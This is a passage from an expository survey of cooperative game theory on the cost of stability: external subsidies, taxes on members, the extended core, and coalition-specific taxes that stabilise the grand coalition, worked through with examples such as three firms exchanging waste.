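| Superadditive weighted voting | below 2 | below 2 | simple majority: ratio 7/4 |
| Superadditive, only size counts | 2 − 2/(n + 1) | 7/4 | simple majority: ratio 7/4 |

### Paying players to stay or charging them to leave

A subsidy of 1/2 stabilises the coalition of three firms, as does a charge of 1/6 per departing member or 1/3 per departing coalition. In every game with n players, the smallest stabilising subsidy is n times the smallest charge per member. If a division is stable when each leaver pays ε, giving every player an extra ε makes it stable without the charge, at a cost of nε. Taking ε back from every player and restoring the charge reverses the step. Bachrach and colleagues credit this relation to Bejan and Gómez, who in 2009 studied subsidies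 that the players finance themselves.

The relation between the subsidy and a charge per coalition depends on the game. The smallest charge per coalition is at most n − 1 times the smallest charge per member, so the subsidy is at least n/(n − 1) times the charge per coalition. The three firms are exactly at this limit, since their charge per coalition is 1/3 and their subsidy is 3/2 times that, or 1/2. A summary table in the 2018 paper prints the factor as (n − 1)/n, which is apparently upside down, since the proof gives n/(n − 1).

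The subsidy has to be larger than the charge because it also increases the amount the firms must distribute. Firms j and k can earn 4 by leaving, so i can take at most 2 of the 6 units. Likewise, j can take at most 1 and k at most 2. These limits add up to 5, which is 1 less than the firms have to distribute. A charge of ε per coalition raises each limit by ε, so the gap closes when 3ε = 1. A subsidy of Δ raises each limit by Δ but also adds Δ to the total, so the gap closes only when 2Δ = 1. Meir makes the same comparison geometrically, with a triangle of divisions that grows as the subsidy rises.

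In a superadditive game, the subsidy is also at most √n times the smallest charge per coalition that stabilises the game. The proof uses optimal balanced weights on intersecting coalitions, which add up to at most √n. A charge of ε per coalition therefore lowers the weighted total of their values by at most ε√n. If the charge stabilises the game, it brings this total down to v(N) or below. The subsidy equals the original total minus v(N), so it is at most ε√n. In the seven-player projective plane, an equal division gives each line 3/7, so the smallest charge is 4/7. The subsidy is 4/3, which is 7/3 times the charge and close to the maximum of √7. Without superadditivity the factor can be as large as n, as in the game where every coalition earns 1.

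This bound is often much tighter than the limit on the ratio. In the game of pairs with 101 players, the ratio limit of √101 allows a subsidy of up to about 452. The smallest charge per coalition is about 0.495, so this bound limits the subsidy to about 5, and the actual subsidy is 0.5.

All these figures assume that the players can divide their earnings and the subsidy together. If they have already agreed how to share v(N) and nobody will accept less, the regulator can only top up their payoffs. If the agreed shares are 7/3, 4/3 and 7/3, it can give each player another 1/6 and spend the minimum of 1/2. If the players split v(N) equally, it must raise i and k to 2.5 each while j keeps 2, which costs 1. It must spend 2/3 if they use the Shapley value.

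Divisions that are stable at the smallest charge per member can always be stabilised with the minimum subsidy, because giving every player the same top-up is enough. Meir conjectured that the same is true for the smallest charge per coalition. He verified this for two and three players and left larger games open.

### Paying for a coalition that wastes money

So far the grand coalition has been worth keeping, but the definition of the cost of stability does not require this. Suppose two players earn 3 each alone but only 4 together. Each must receive at least 3 to stay, so a regulator has to add 2, which only replaces what the players lost by merging.

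A charge for leaving can do the same harm at no cost to the regulator. If each player must pay 1 to leave, an equal split of the 4 units is stable, but the players are in total 2 units worse off than they would be apart. So stability alone is not evidence that an intervention has helped.

Bachrach and colleagues give a general lower bound that detects this kind of waste. The subsidy must be at least the total earnings of the best coalition structure minus v(N), because the members of each coalition in that structure must together receive at least what their coalition could earn. In the two-player example, this difference is 2, which is the whole subsidy. In a superadditive game the difference is never positive, so any subsidy is due to overlapping threats, as with the three firms.

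Amar (2026), in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, finds the exact subsidy for a class of cost games where merging never saves money. In these games, any group costs at least as much as its members would cost separately. The gap is

G = c(N) − Σ c({i}),

the cost of the grand coalition minus the total cost of its members alone. The core is non-empty only if G is zero, and otherwise the smallest subsidy is exactly G. No player will pay more than the cost of going alone, so the players' contributions cannot exceed Σ c({i}). If each pays exactly that amount, no group can save by leaving. Meir had already noted in 2014 that the answer is this simple when costs are superadditive. Amar's condition is somewhat broader, and Amar also checked the proof in the formal language Lean.

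Amar applies the idea to travellers who slow one another down on shared roads. In one example, two travellers would each have a cost of 4 if the other stayed at home, but their lowest total cost when both travel is 9. A subsidy of 1 closes the gap and lets each of them pay 4.

The two travellers cannot both have the roads to themselves, so they could not both get the solo cost of 4, and the gap here does not mean that cooperating wastes money. Suppose instead that a traveller who breaks the agreement still finds the other on the road. The agreed routes cost the travellers 4 and 5, and switching alone would raise these costs to 7 and 8, so neither would switch and no subsidy is necessary. Before treating the difference between separate and joint values as waste, a regulator has to know whether the players could obtain their separate values at the same time.

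### Stabilising the best coalition structure

A regulator can avoid paying for waste by supporting the best coalition structure instead of the grand coalition. Bachrach and colleagues, and also Meir, analyse this with the superadditive cover, which they take from a 1974 paper by Aumann and Drèze. It replaces v(S) with v*(S), the most that the members of S could earn if they were free to split into separate coalitions. The new game is always superadditive, because two disjoint groups that merge can keep the arrangement each had before.

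Replacing v by v* does not change which payoffs are stable. If every coalition S receives at least v(S), then a group that splits into several coalitions already receives at least the sum of their values. The smallest stable total therefore stays the same, but the players now earn v*(N) instead of v(N). The subsidy for the best structure equals the subsidy for the grand coalition minus the value lost by forming the grand coalition, which is v*(N) − v(N).

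For the two players who earn 3 each alone, v*(N) is 6 and the subsidy falls from 2 to zero. In the three-firm game, suppose that the pairs still earn 4, 5 and 4, but all three firms together earn only 4.5. The smallest stable total is still 6.5, so the grand coalition needs a subsidy of 2. The best structure, with i and k together and j alone, earns 5 and needs only 1.5. The other 0.5 of the grand coalition's subsidy would only make up for the grand coalition earning less than the best structure.

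The regulator pays the entire 1.5 to firm j for staying by itself. Firms i and k earn 5 together and take 2.5 each, while j earns nothing apart from the subsidy. Without the subsidy, j could lure one of them away by accepting a small share of a partnership. With it, j can't offer either firm more than 2.5 without making itself worse off.

Because v* is superadditive, the √n limit applies to every game with non-negative values if the ratio uses the earnings of the best coalition structure instead of v(N). The limit of n for monotone games therefore includes the cost of holding together a grand coalition whose players might earn more in separate coalitions.

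### When fewer coalitions can leave

The limits above apply when any group of players can leave together. In practice, members of a large group may find it hard to communicate or trust one another. Meir shows that if only coalitions of at most k players can leave a superadditive game, the ratio is at most k. With 100 players, the limit falls from 10 to 2 if only single players and pairs can leave.

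A simple payment scheme proves this bound. Choose the most valuable coalition of at most k players, then the most valuable one that shares no member with it, and repeat until no players are left. Pay each player the full value of the chosen coalition they belong to. The chosen coalitions are disjoint, so their values add up to at most v(N). Each has at most k members, so the payments add up to at most kv(N). Take any coalition S that could leave, and find the first chosen coalition that shares a member with it. S was still available at that point, so the chosen coalition is worth at least as much as S. The shared member alone therefore receives at least v(S).

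Meir also considers players linked by a network, where a coalition can form only if its members are connected through links within the coalition. Earlier work had shown that if the network is a tree, which has no loops, the best coalition structure needs no subsidy. For other networks, Meir uses treewidth, a whole number that measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and networks with many interlocking loops have higher values. If the treewidth is k, the ratio for the best structure is at most k + 1, and some games reach this limit for every k between 2 and √n.

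Limiting the number of links per player does not have the same effect. Any superadditive game with values of 0 and 1 can be embedded in a three-dimensional grid, where each player has at most six links. The projective-plane games are such games, so the ratio can be arbitrarily high even with this limit.

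## Paying the subsidy from taxes on the members, 2003 to 2018

A regulator with no money of its own can raise the subsidy by taxing the players. In the hospital example, the mayor could charge each of the three hospitals $0.5 million, whether or not it joins the others, and put the $1.5 million towards the advanced machine. Each hospital would then pay $2.5 million for the machine and $0.5 million in tax, or $3 million in total. This equal split of the full price was not stable without the tax, but it is now, because two hospitals that buy a standard machine for $5 million still owe $1 million in tax and so save nothing by leaving.

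Gómez (2003), in *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept*, proposed a scheme of this kind with taxes proportional to income. Bejan and Gómez (2009), in *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games*, extended it to a family of tax rules. Bachrach and colleagues, who defined the cost of stability at about the same time, describe the two lines of work as independent.

### Why the budget balances

Let tᵢ ≥ 0 be the tax that player i owes, and let t(S) be the total that the members of S owe. The regulator collects t(N) from the players and pays the same amount to the grand coalition if it forms.

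Suppose each of the three firms owes a tax of 1/6. If they all stay, they can divide their own 6 units and a subsidy of 0.5 as 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Their taxes then raise 0.5, which covers the subsidy, and the firms keep 7/3, 4/3 and 7/3, or 6 units in all. If i and k leave, they earn 5, owe 1/3 in tax and keep 14/3, the same total they get by staying.

In general, a final division x is stable under the scheme if

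x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − t(S) for every coalition S other than N.

The scheme fails if firms that leave the coalition can avoid the tax. If firms i and k left, they would keep all 5 units, and raising the tax would not help. The final payoffs would still add up to 6, and each pair would have to receive at least what it could earn on its own, which is impossible because the core is empty. If leavers can avoid only half the tax, the scheme still works, but the tax has to double to 1/3 per firm.

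The regulator also must not refund the tax to firms that leave, because a refund would have the same effect as never taxing them. If i and k leave, the regulator still collects 0.5 from the three firms and pays no subsidy, so it makes a profit.

### The extended core

The extended core consists of the divisions of v(N) that are stable with the lowest possible total tax. It is never empty, and it equals the core when the core is non-empty, because no tax is then necessary.

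The extended core consists of the divisions that are stable with the smallest subsidy, after deducting taxes that add up to that subsidy. For the three firms, the only such division before tax is (2.5, 1.5, 2.5), but the regulator can split the tax of 0.5 among them in any way. The extended core is therefore a triangle with corners at (2, 1.5, 2.5), (2.5, 1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5, 2), where a single firm pays the whole tax. Equal taxes lead to the centre of the triangle, which is also the least core. The Shapley value lies outside the triangle because it gives firm j 10/6, more than the 1.5 that j receives even before tax.

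The lowest total tax equals the cost of stability, and therefore n times the smallest charge per member. Zou and colleagues call this result partly folklore and prove it in both directions. If x is stable with taxes t, refunding every player's tax gives each coalition S a total of x(S) + t(S), which is at least v(S), so an outside subsidy of t(N) would have been enough. Conversely, if a division is stable with an outside subsidy of Δ, the regulator can recover the subsidy by taxing every player Δ/n. No coalition gains by leaving, because its members owe the same tax either way. The proof does not use superadditivity. For the three firms, the total tax is 0.5, or 1/6 each.

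### A tax on income

In Gómez's original version, everyone pays the same share of their income. For the three firms, a tax of 1/13 on 6.5 units raises the 0.5 needed and leaves the same payoffs as the proportional charge on departing coalitions. Gómez also describes the arrangement as a loan, in which the players borrow 0.5, agree on a stable division of 6.5 and repay in proportion to what they received. The loan has the same weakness, since the lender must be able to collect from firms that have left.

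The lowest tax rate that achieves stability is 1 − v(N)/(v(N) + Δ), where Δ is the cost of stability. Because the subsidy is bounded in superadditive games, this rate is at most 1 − 1/√n, or 90% with 100 players. With three players, the exact limit is one third.

One of Gómez's examples reaches it. People stuck in the desert have a valuable trunk that any two of them can carry out but no one can carry alone, so every group of two or more earns 1. With n people, the necessary rate is 1 − 2/n, which is one third for three people and 98% for 100. The rate for 100 people is higher than any superadditive game of that size could require. This game is not superadditive, because in the model fifty separate pairs can each earn the value of the one trunk.

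Gómez prefers a tax on income to a flat charge because a flat charge can exceed what a coalition earns. In another example, three players earn 1, 2 and 3 alone, the pairs earn 7, 8 and 9, and all three together earn 10. The smallest flat charge per coalition that stabilises the game is 4/3, which is more than player 1 earns alone. An income tax of 1/6 also stabilises the game, and player 1 could always pay it.

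### Dividing the money as a game between two opponents

Gómez arrived at the extended core through a game that Robert Aumann had used to prove the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. In this game, one opponent, A, picks one of the original players, and the other, B, picks a coalition S that earns something. If A's player belongs to S, B pays A the amount v(N)/v(S). Otherwise B pays nothing.

A does best to choose at random. Suppose A picks firms i, j and k with probabilities 5/13, 3/13 and 5/13. If B picks the pair ij, it includes A's firm with probability 8/13, in which case B pays A 6/4, so A's expected payment is 12/13. The expected payment is the same for the other two pairs.

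We can read A's probabilities as shares of v(N), which give a division x. When B picks S, A's expected payment is x(S)/v(S), the amount S receives as a fraction of what it could earn. A chooses x to make the lowest such fraction as high as possible, while B looks for the coalition with the lowest fraction. B can hold the payment to 1 by choosing N. The core is non-empty exactly when A can guarantee 1.

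If the core is empty, the most A can guarantee is some number ω below 1, and 1 − ω is the lowest income tax rate that works. A's best strategies, read as shares of v(N), form Gómez's version of the extended core. The coalitions B picks in its best strategy are the ones that make the core empty. For the three firms, B picks ij and jk with probability 4/13 each and ik with probability 5/13. Each probability is the pair's balanced weight of one half times its value, divided by 6.5.

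The same fractions give the tax rate needed when the regulator has chosen a division for other reasons. Under an equal split, i and k receive 4 of the 5 units they could earn, so the rate must be 20%. Under the Shapley value, they receive 26/30 of those 5 units, so the rate must be about 13%.

### Markets and public goods

Any cooperative game can be generated by an economy in which people supply indivisible amounts of labour. In *A market interpretation of the proportional extended core*, Bejan and Gómez (2012) show that such an economy always has an equilibrium when a central authority taxes income and subsidises production. The equilibria with the lowest tax give exactly the divisions in Gómez's 2003 extended core.

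The 2009 work also discusses an application to public goods, which builds on a theory of individual prices. *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods and infinitely many commodities* (2025) explains that Andreu Mas-Colell proposed in 1980 giving each person their own schedule of prices for access to public goods, with ordinary taxes and subsidies as special cases. He showed that such prices can support any efficient outcome. If there is only one private good and no price is negative, the outcomes they support are those in the Foley core, where no group would do better by leaving and providing public goods for itself.

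So if this core is empty, no system of non-negative prices can lead to an equilibrium, and a subsidy financed by taxes is one remedy. Taxes that people owe wherever they get a service are familiar in this setting. For example, parents who send their children to a private school usually still pay the taxes that finance public schools. In 2003, Gómez left open how the scheme relates to Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the costs they impose on others.

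### When players cannot pay in

The proof that connects the subsidy with the charge per member allows negative payoffs. This matters when player 1 earns 2 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone and together they earn 1. The cost of stability is then 1, but the smallest charge, 0.5 per member, works only if player 2 brings in money from elsewhere.

If payoffs cannot be negative, player 1 can receive at most 1 and could gain 1 by leaving. The charge per member must therefore rise to 1, and the cost of stability no longer equals twice the charge.

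Unequal taxes avoid the problem. The regulator can tax player 1 one unit and player 2 nothing. With the subsidy, the players have 2 units. Player 1 receives both and pays 1 back, so the payoffs are 1 and 0, and the total tax still equals the subsidy. In every game without negative values, the regulator can collect the whole subsidy this way without taking more from any player than they have, because a stable division gives no player less than zero and its total is at least as large as the subsidy.

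For equal charges, Bachrach and colleagues give a range instead of the identity. In a monotone game whose payoffs cannot be negative, the subsidy is at least twice and at most n times the smallest charge per member. The upper limit holds because ruling out negative payoffs can only raise the charge.

The argument for the lower limit starts from a division that is stable with the smallest subsidy, Δ. If two players each receive at least Δ/2, the regulator can take Δ/2 from both. Otherwise, at most one player receives that much, and that player receives no more than v(N), since no coalition in a monotone game earns more than that and a higher payment would be wasted. The others therefore have at least Δ between them, which the regulator can take without any of them losing more than Δ/2. In both cases, a charge of Δ/2 per member is enough.

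The lower limit depends on monotonicity. Suppose player 1 earns 100 alone, players 2 and 3 earn 1 together, and player 1 adds nothing to any coalition of others, so all three together earn only 1. The subsidy is then 100, but the charge per member is at least 99.

The identity can fail even when the game is superadditive. If a fourth firm with no waste to exchange moves into the industrial park, it earns nothing and adds nothing to any group. The game is still superadditive and the subsidy is still 0.5, so an equal tax would now be 1/8 each, leaving the fourth firm with −1/8. If payoffs cannot be negative, the smallest charge is again 1/6 per member, and the subsidy is three times the charge instead of four times.

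An income tax would take nothing from this firm. But if the firm earned 1 unit wherever it worked, the tax rate would be 1/15 and it would keep 14/15 of a unit, whereas a subsidy from outside would leave it with the full unit. Taxing the members to pay for the subsidy can therefore make a firm worse off than it would be without a regulator, even in a superadditive game.

### Debts that belong to groups

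The regulator may not want to decide who pays the tax. Gonzalez and Grabisch (2012), in *Preserving coalitional rationality for non-balanced games*, postpone the decision by distributing v(N) among groups as well as individuals. The total for a coalition S is the sum of the amounts given to its members, to the smaller groups inside it and to S itself. This total must be at least v(S), and the total for N must be exactly v(N). If the core is empty, some groups receive negative amounts, which are debts that their members must divide among themselves later.

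The extended core fits this description. Firms i, j and k receive 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and together owe 0.5. Each pair receives exactly what it could earn on its own, so once the firms divide the debt, at least two pairs have less than that. The three therefore stay together only if a firm that leaves still owes its share of the debt.

Stable distributions are easy to find when debts are allowed, but there are infinitely many of them. For example, the regulator can pay a player an extra 1000 units and place a debt of 1000 on a pair that includes the player. Gonzalez and Grabisch therefore look for distributions that leave the groups as little as possible to negotiate over. If they measure this by the sum of the absolute values of all amounts assigned to groups, the smallest total debt is the cost of stability, and the individual payments are the same as the pre-tax payments in the extended core.

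The difference is that smaller groups may carry some of the debt. In one of their examples, three players earn 20, 40 and 30 alone, every pair earns 40, and all three together earn 50. The players receive 20, 40 and 30, so they owe 40 in total. All three can owe this together, or the three pairs can owe 20, 10 and 10. The pairs can carry these debts because each pair earns less than its members earn separately.

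No pair of the three firms can take on a debt, since each pair receives only what it could earn on its own. Gonzalez and Grabisch call such coalitions autonomous and show that every game with an empty core has at least one. A group inside an autonomous coalition cannot carry any of the minimum debt, so here N carries all of it. If only pairs could have debts, the total debt would have to double to 1. In one solution, the firms receive 8/3, 5/3 and 8/3, and each pair owes 1/3. If each pair splits its debt evenly, the firms end up with 7/3, 4/3 and 7/3, the same payoffs as under equal taxes.

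### The highest total tax

The regulator can also tax each departing coalition exactly what it would gain by leaving. The revenue then depends on how the players split up. Chen (2017), in *Undominated nonnegative excesses and core extensions of transferable utility games*, looks for the divisions of v(N) that minimise the highest total tax the players could owe in any coalition structure. These divisions form the min-max tax core. The least core instead contains the divisions that minimise the highest tax on any single coalition.

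The min-max tax core and the least core can differ when merging loses value. In the earlier example, two players earn 3 each alone but only 4 together. If they split the 4 units equally, each would owe 1 in tax after leaving, for a total of 2. If they split them 3 and 1, the first would owe nothing and the second 2, again a total of 2. The min-max tax core contains every division that gives neither player more than 3, but the least core contains only the equal split.

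Chen shows that the two sets coincide in superadditive games with an empty core. If several coalitions in a coalition structure would gain by leaving under a division x, they can be merged into one. By superadditivity, the merged coalition earns at least as much as they earned separately, and its members' payoffs under x are unchanged, so it would gain at least as much by leaving as the separate coalitions would in total. The merged coalition cannot be the grand coalition, which gains nothing. Under any division, the highest total tax in a structure therefore equals the highest tax on a single coalition, so a division that minimises one also minimises the other.

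The condition that the core is empty matters because a balanced game needs no tax. In a balanced game, the min-max tax core contains every division in the core, whereas the least core contains only those with the largest safety margin.

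## Taxing each coalition only as much as stability requires, 2013

The flat charges and the taxes on members both fall unnecessarily on coalitions that have nothing to gain by leaving. A charge of 1/3 per departing coalition stabilises the three firms, but it also applies to a single firm, which earns nothing alone. Zick and colleagues looked for taxes that avoid this problem. Their regulator sets a separate tax for each coalition, which the coalition owes only if it leaves.

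### Maximal-stable games

A regulator starts with a game v that has no negative values and taxes some coalitions, lowering their values until the core is non-empty. The resulting game v* is maximal-stable if no other stable game gives every coalition S a value of at least v*(S) and at most v(S). This means that cutting any one tax, with the others unchanged, would empty the core.

A tax of 4 on firms j and k stabilises the three-firm game, since i can then take all 6 units. The resulting game is not maximal-stable, because a tax of 1 on the same pair is enough if the firms receive 3, 1 and 2.

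The definition would let the regulator tax the grand coalition too, but a maximal-stable game never includes such a tax, so the players always have the full v(N) to divide. Suppose v*(N) were below v(N), and let x be a division in the core of v*. If the regulator restored the missing amount to the grand coalition and the players shared it equally, every coalition would receive more than it did under x. The new game would therefore still be stable, and N would have a higher value in it than in v*, which contradicts v* being maximal-stable.

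A similar argument fixes the value of every other coalition. Take a division x in the core of v*. Stability requires v*(S) ≤ x(S), and a tax cannot raise a value, so v*(S) ≤ v(S). If v*(S) were below both limits, the regulator could raise it to the lower of the two, and x would still be stable. Hence

v*(S) = min{v(S), x(S)} for every coalition S other than N.

The tax on S is then max(0, v(S) − x(S)), the amount S would gain by leaving if there were no tax. A coalition that would gain nothing by leaving is not taxed.

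The taxes therefore largely determine the payoffs. In every division that is stable under a given set of these taxes, each taxed coalition receives exactly its after-tax value. Because a division determines the taxes through the formula, two different maximal-stable games never share a stable division.

Taxes can stabilise a game without fixing each player's payoff. In an example from Zick and colleagues, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, players 3 and 4 earn 4 together, all four earn 4 together, and every other coalition earns nothing. A tax of 1 on the coalition of players 3 and 4 stabilises the game. Players 1 and 2 then receive 1 between them and players 3 and 4 receive 3, but each pair can split its share in any way.

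### The smallest total tax

Among all the taxes that work, Zick and colleagues look for those with the smallest sum. Write t(S) for the tax on S. The linear program is to minimise Σ t(S) subject to

x(S) + t(S) ≥ v(S) for every S other than N, x(N) = v(N),

with no tax and no payoff below zero. Any solution gives a maximal-stable game, because otherwise the regulator could cut one of the taxes and lower the sum.

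For the three firms, adding the conditions for the three pairs gives 12 + Σ t(S) ≥ 13, so the total tax is at least 1. The regulator can reach this minimum by splitting a tax of 1 among the pairs in any way, such as 1/3 on each pair or all of it on the pair i and k.

| Tax on ij | Tax on ik | Tax on jk | Payoffs (i, j, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/3, 4/3, 7/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
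| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 13/6, 10/6, 13/6 |

Each firm gains from a tax on the other two. If the tax on i and k is t, they have to accept 5 − t between them, which leaves 1 + t for j. Firms i and k each receive 2 plus the tax on the pair that excludes them. Choosing between taxes with the same total therefore determines who gets the last unit of the 6, and the firms will probably disagree about it. Firm j would want the whole tax to fall on i and k.

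The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which no tax on individual members could stabilise at the minimum total of 0.5. The divisions that the lowest coalition taxes can stabilise form a triangle with corners at (3, 1, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The extended core is the smaller triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the larger one's sides.

A regulator with no view on who should gain can instead minimise the sum of the squared taxes, as *On the closest balanced game* proposes. These taxes have the same form, min{v(S), x(S)}, but the solution is always unique. For the three firms, it is a tax of 1/3 on each pair. This rule usually leaves the players nothing to bargain over, because the resulting game has a single stable division. In simulations with random games, this happened in about two thirds of cases with three players, 94% with four and 99.9% with five.

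Every maximal-stable version of the three-firm game has a total tax of 1. The totals differ in a four-player game where player 1 can earn 1 with any partner, players 2, 3 and 4 can together earn 1 without player 1, and no larger group can earn more than 1. If player 1 receives everything, only the coalition 234 has a reason to leave, and a tax of 1 on it is enough. If player 2 receives everything, the coalitions 13, 14 and 134 each need a tax of 1. Both taxed games are maximal-stable, but the total tax is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

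### How the total compares with the subsidy

The smallest total tax is at least the cost of stability Δ. For some balanced weights, the weighted total of coalition values exceeds v(N) by Δ. The taxes must lower that total by at least Δ. Since no weight is greater than 1, the taxes must add up to at least Δ.

The minimum total tax also has an upper limit. Taxes on individual members that add up to Δ stabilise the game, and each player belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 coalitions besides N, so all these coalitions together would owe (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)Δ. Zick and colleagues point out that separate coalition taxes can always stabilise the game with a total no higher than this. For the three firms, the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 1.5. The actual minimum of 1 is below the upper limit because taxes on members also charge each single firm 1/6 for leaving.

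In the three-player majority game, where any two players together earn 1 and so do all three, the smallest total tax is 1 and the cost of stability is 1/2. Zick and colleagues write that the cost of stability equals the optimal tax in this game, but it is the tax on each pair that is equal under both schemes, at 1/3.

### When only size counts

The linear program has an explicit solution when a coalition's value depends only on its size. Let f(s) be the value of a coalition with s members. Then the cheapest taxes are

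t(S) = max(0, f(s) − (s/n)f(n)),

which is what a coalition of size s would gain by leaving an equal split.

An equal split is among the best divisions. Because the players are interchangeable, rearranging their payoffs in an optimal division doesn't change the total tax, and the average over all possible rearrangements is the equal split. The tax on a coalition is either zero or the amount by which its payoff falls short, so its tax under the equal split is at most the average of its taxes under the rearranged divisions. The equal split therefore needs no more total tax than the optimal division.

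In a five-player game where any coalition of at least three players earns 1, the cost of stability is 2/3, so equal taxes on members would be 2/15 each.

| Members leaving | Earnings | Cheapest coalition tax | Tax owed if each member owes 2/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4/15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 8/15 |

A group of three would gain most by leaving, and it faces the same tax whether there is one tax for all coalitions or a separate tax for each. Groups of other sizes face lower taxes under the separate scheme, which reduces the total across all coalitions from 10 to 5.

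Zick and colleagues also compare the two schemes in the worst case, assuming that the game is superadditive. At least n/s − 1 separate coalitions of size s fit into N, so f(s) can be at most s/(n − s) times f(n). Putting this into the formula limits the tax on a coalition of size s to

s²/(n(n − s)) · f(n).

Zick and colleagues compare their tax with a uniform tax of f(n)/n on every member, which is enough in all such games because the subsidy never exceeds f(n). A coalition of size s would owe (s/n)f(n) under the uniform tax, and their tax is s/(n − s) times that amount. A coalition with up to a third of the players therefore saves at least half, and one with up to a quarter saves at least two thirds. They find this appealing because small groups are often thought more likely to form.

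When a coalition contains more than half the players, s/(n − s) exceeds 1, and the paper concludes that large coalitions may face a higher tax than under the benchmark. That conclusion comes from a loose bound. No coalition in a superadditive game with non-negative values earns more than f(n), so the tax on a large coalition is at most (1 − s/n)f(n), which is less than (s/n)f(n) when s exceeds n/2.

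The promised savings also depend on the benchmark, which is often far more than a particular game needs. In the game where players can work only in pairs, equal taxes of 1/202 on each of 101 members are enough. Two players who leave would then owe 1/101, which is also the lowest coalition tax that would stop them from leaving, so they save nothing. Only groups with an odd number of members owe less under coalition taxes, because they could not gain by leaving and so need no tax. In every game of this type, a coalition tax is never higher than the total of equal taxes on the coalition's members that stabilise an equal split. Those equal taxes must at least cancel the coalition's gain from leaving, and the coalition tax does no more than cancel it.

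### When a simpler charge is already the cheapest

A regulator may prefer one rate for everyone to a schedule with a separate entry for each coalition. Zick and colleagues worked out when the simple charges are as good. Since every coalition that faces a tax must be left with exactly what its members receive in a stable division x, the conditions are strict:

- a flat charge of ε per coalition can be maximal-stable only if v(S) = x(S) + ε for every S other than N;
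- a charge of ε per member can be only if v(S) = x(S) + ε|S|, so that each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition short of N;
- a proportional charge can be only if the same fraction of v(S) equals x(S) for every S other than N that earns anything.

The first two conditions rule out every superadditive game with an empty core. Under the first, two players in a game with three or more players would earn x₁ + x₂ + 2ε separately but only x₁ + x₂ + ε as a pair, so merging would lose value. Under the second, the values of any coalition and of the coalition of players outside it would add up to nε more than v(N).

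More than one tax can meet the third condition. For the three firms, the proportional tax of 1/13 takes nothing from single firms, and the amounts it takes from the pairs add up to the minimum of 1. A flat charge that exempts single firms would also reach the minimum. Zick and colleagues treat unreliability as another charge of this kind, since each member of a departing coalition might drop out before the work is done. If each firm would drop out independently with a probability of about 4%, a pair would complete its exchange with probability 12/13, so its expected earnings would fall by 1/13, as they do under the proportional tax.

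### Leaving stand-alone earnings alone

The linear program requires only that no payoff is negative, so the lowest total tax can include a tax on a player for working alone. This can happen even in a superadditive game. Suppose that any three of players 1 to 4 earn 1, that all four also earn 1, and that player 5 adds 1 to any coalition and earns 1 alone. Paying player 5 1 and the others 1/4 each requires a tax of 1/4 on each of eight coalitions, or 2 in total. Paying player 5 only 2/3 and the others 1/3 each reduces the total to 5/3, but this includes a tax of 1/3 on player 5 for working alone.

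In a superadditive game, a regulator can always stabilise the grand coalition by taxing only groups of two or more, without a subsidy and without taxing what anyone can earn alone. This follows from the tax formula, though Zick and colleagues do not state it. Superadditivity implies that v(N) is at least the sum of the players' stand-alone values, so the regulator can choose a division x of v(N) that gives every player at least v({i}). If the regulator then taxes each coalition S of two or more players by max(0, v(S) − x(S)), no player or group gains by leaving. A group that left and paid the tax would still keep x(S), which is at least what its members could earn separately.

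The deduction uses only the comparison between v(N) and the stand-alone values, so it also covers some games that are not superadditive. *On the closest balanced game* gives an example with four companies that earn 32, 25, 27 and 16 alone and 100 together. Minimising the squared taxes cuts the first company's stand-alone value from 32 to 22.26. But the stand-alone values add up to 100, so each company can receive what it earns alone. Taxes of 11 on {3, 4}, 11 on {1, 2, 3}, 6 on {1, 2, 4} and 20 on {2, 3, 4} then keep every coalition from leaving.

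Keeping all four companies together may not be desirable, because company 1 alone and the other three together would earn 32 + 88 = 120, which is 20 more than all four earn together.

If v(N) is less than the sum of the stand-alone values, taxes on groups are not enough. However v(N) is divided, some player would do better alone, so the regulator must either tax single players or add a subsidy of at least the difference. Bachrach and colleagues derived the same lower bound for subsidies without taxes. With group taxes, a subsidy equal to the difference is sufficient, because each player can then receive their stand-alone value. Suppose each of three players earns 2 alone, any pair earns 5 in total, and all three together also earn 5. The difference is 1, so a subsidy of 1 and a tax of 1 on each pair stabilise the game. Without taxes, the subsidy would have to be 2.5.

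### What the total tax measures

The smallest total tax is not an amount that anyone actually pays. If the taxes work, no coalition leaves, so nobody owes anything. Even if they fail, overlapping coalitions cannot all leave and pay at the same time.

In the seven-player projective plane, the sum of the taxes is far more than the regulator could collect. The players are again interchangeable, so an equal split is among the cheapest divisions. Each of the seven lines then needs a tax of 4/7, and the larger winning coalitions need 3/7, 2/7 or 1/7, depending on their size. The taxes on the 63 taxed coalitions add up to 23, while all the players together earn 1. Any two winning coalitions share a player, so at most one could leave and pay, and the regulator could collect at most 4/7.

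The sum also depends on coalitions that make no practical difference. Suppose again that a fourth firm with no waste to exchange joins the three. Every pair that needed a tax now appears twice, once with the newcomer and once without, so the smallest total tax rises from 1 to 2, although the cost of stability stays the same.

Minimising the sum of taxes can lead to harsh results for the same reason. In the game where player 1 earns 1 with any partner, the sum is smallest when player 1 receives everything and the regulator threatens to take all that players 2, 3 and 4 could earn together. The sum is small because only that coalition is taxed. The least core pays player 1 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. That division needs taxes on seven coalitions, totalling 2.2, but none is higher than 2/5. The largest tax that the regulator might have to enforce seems a better measure of the intervention than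 the sum.

One way to correct the sum is to weight its terms. *On the closest balanced game* allows a different weight for each coalition in the squared total, and the higher the weight, the more closely the solution preserves that coalition's value. A regulator could give high weights to groups that are likely to form or that it does not want to penalise for policy reasons, and low weights to groups that are possible only in theory.

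## Computing the payment when there are too many coalitions to list

To find the smallest subsidy or tax, a regulator has to solve a linear program with one constraint for every coalition. A group of n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is 7 for three players and about 10³⁰ for 100, so the program for a large group is too long to write down.

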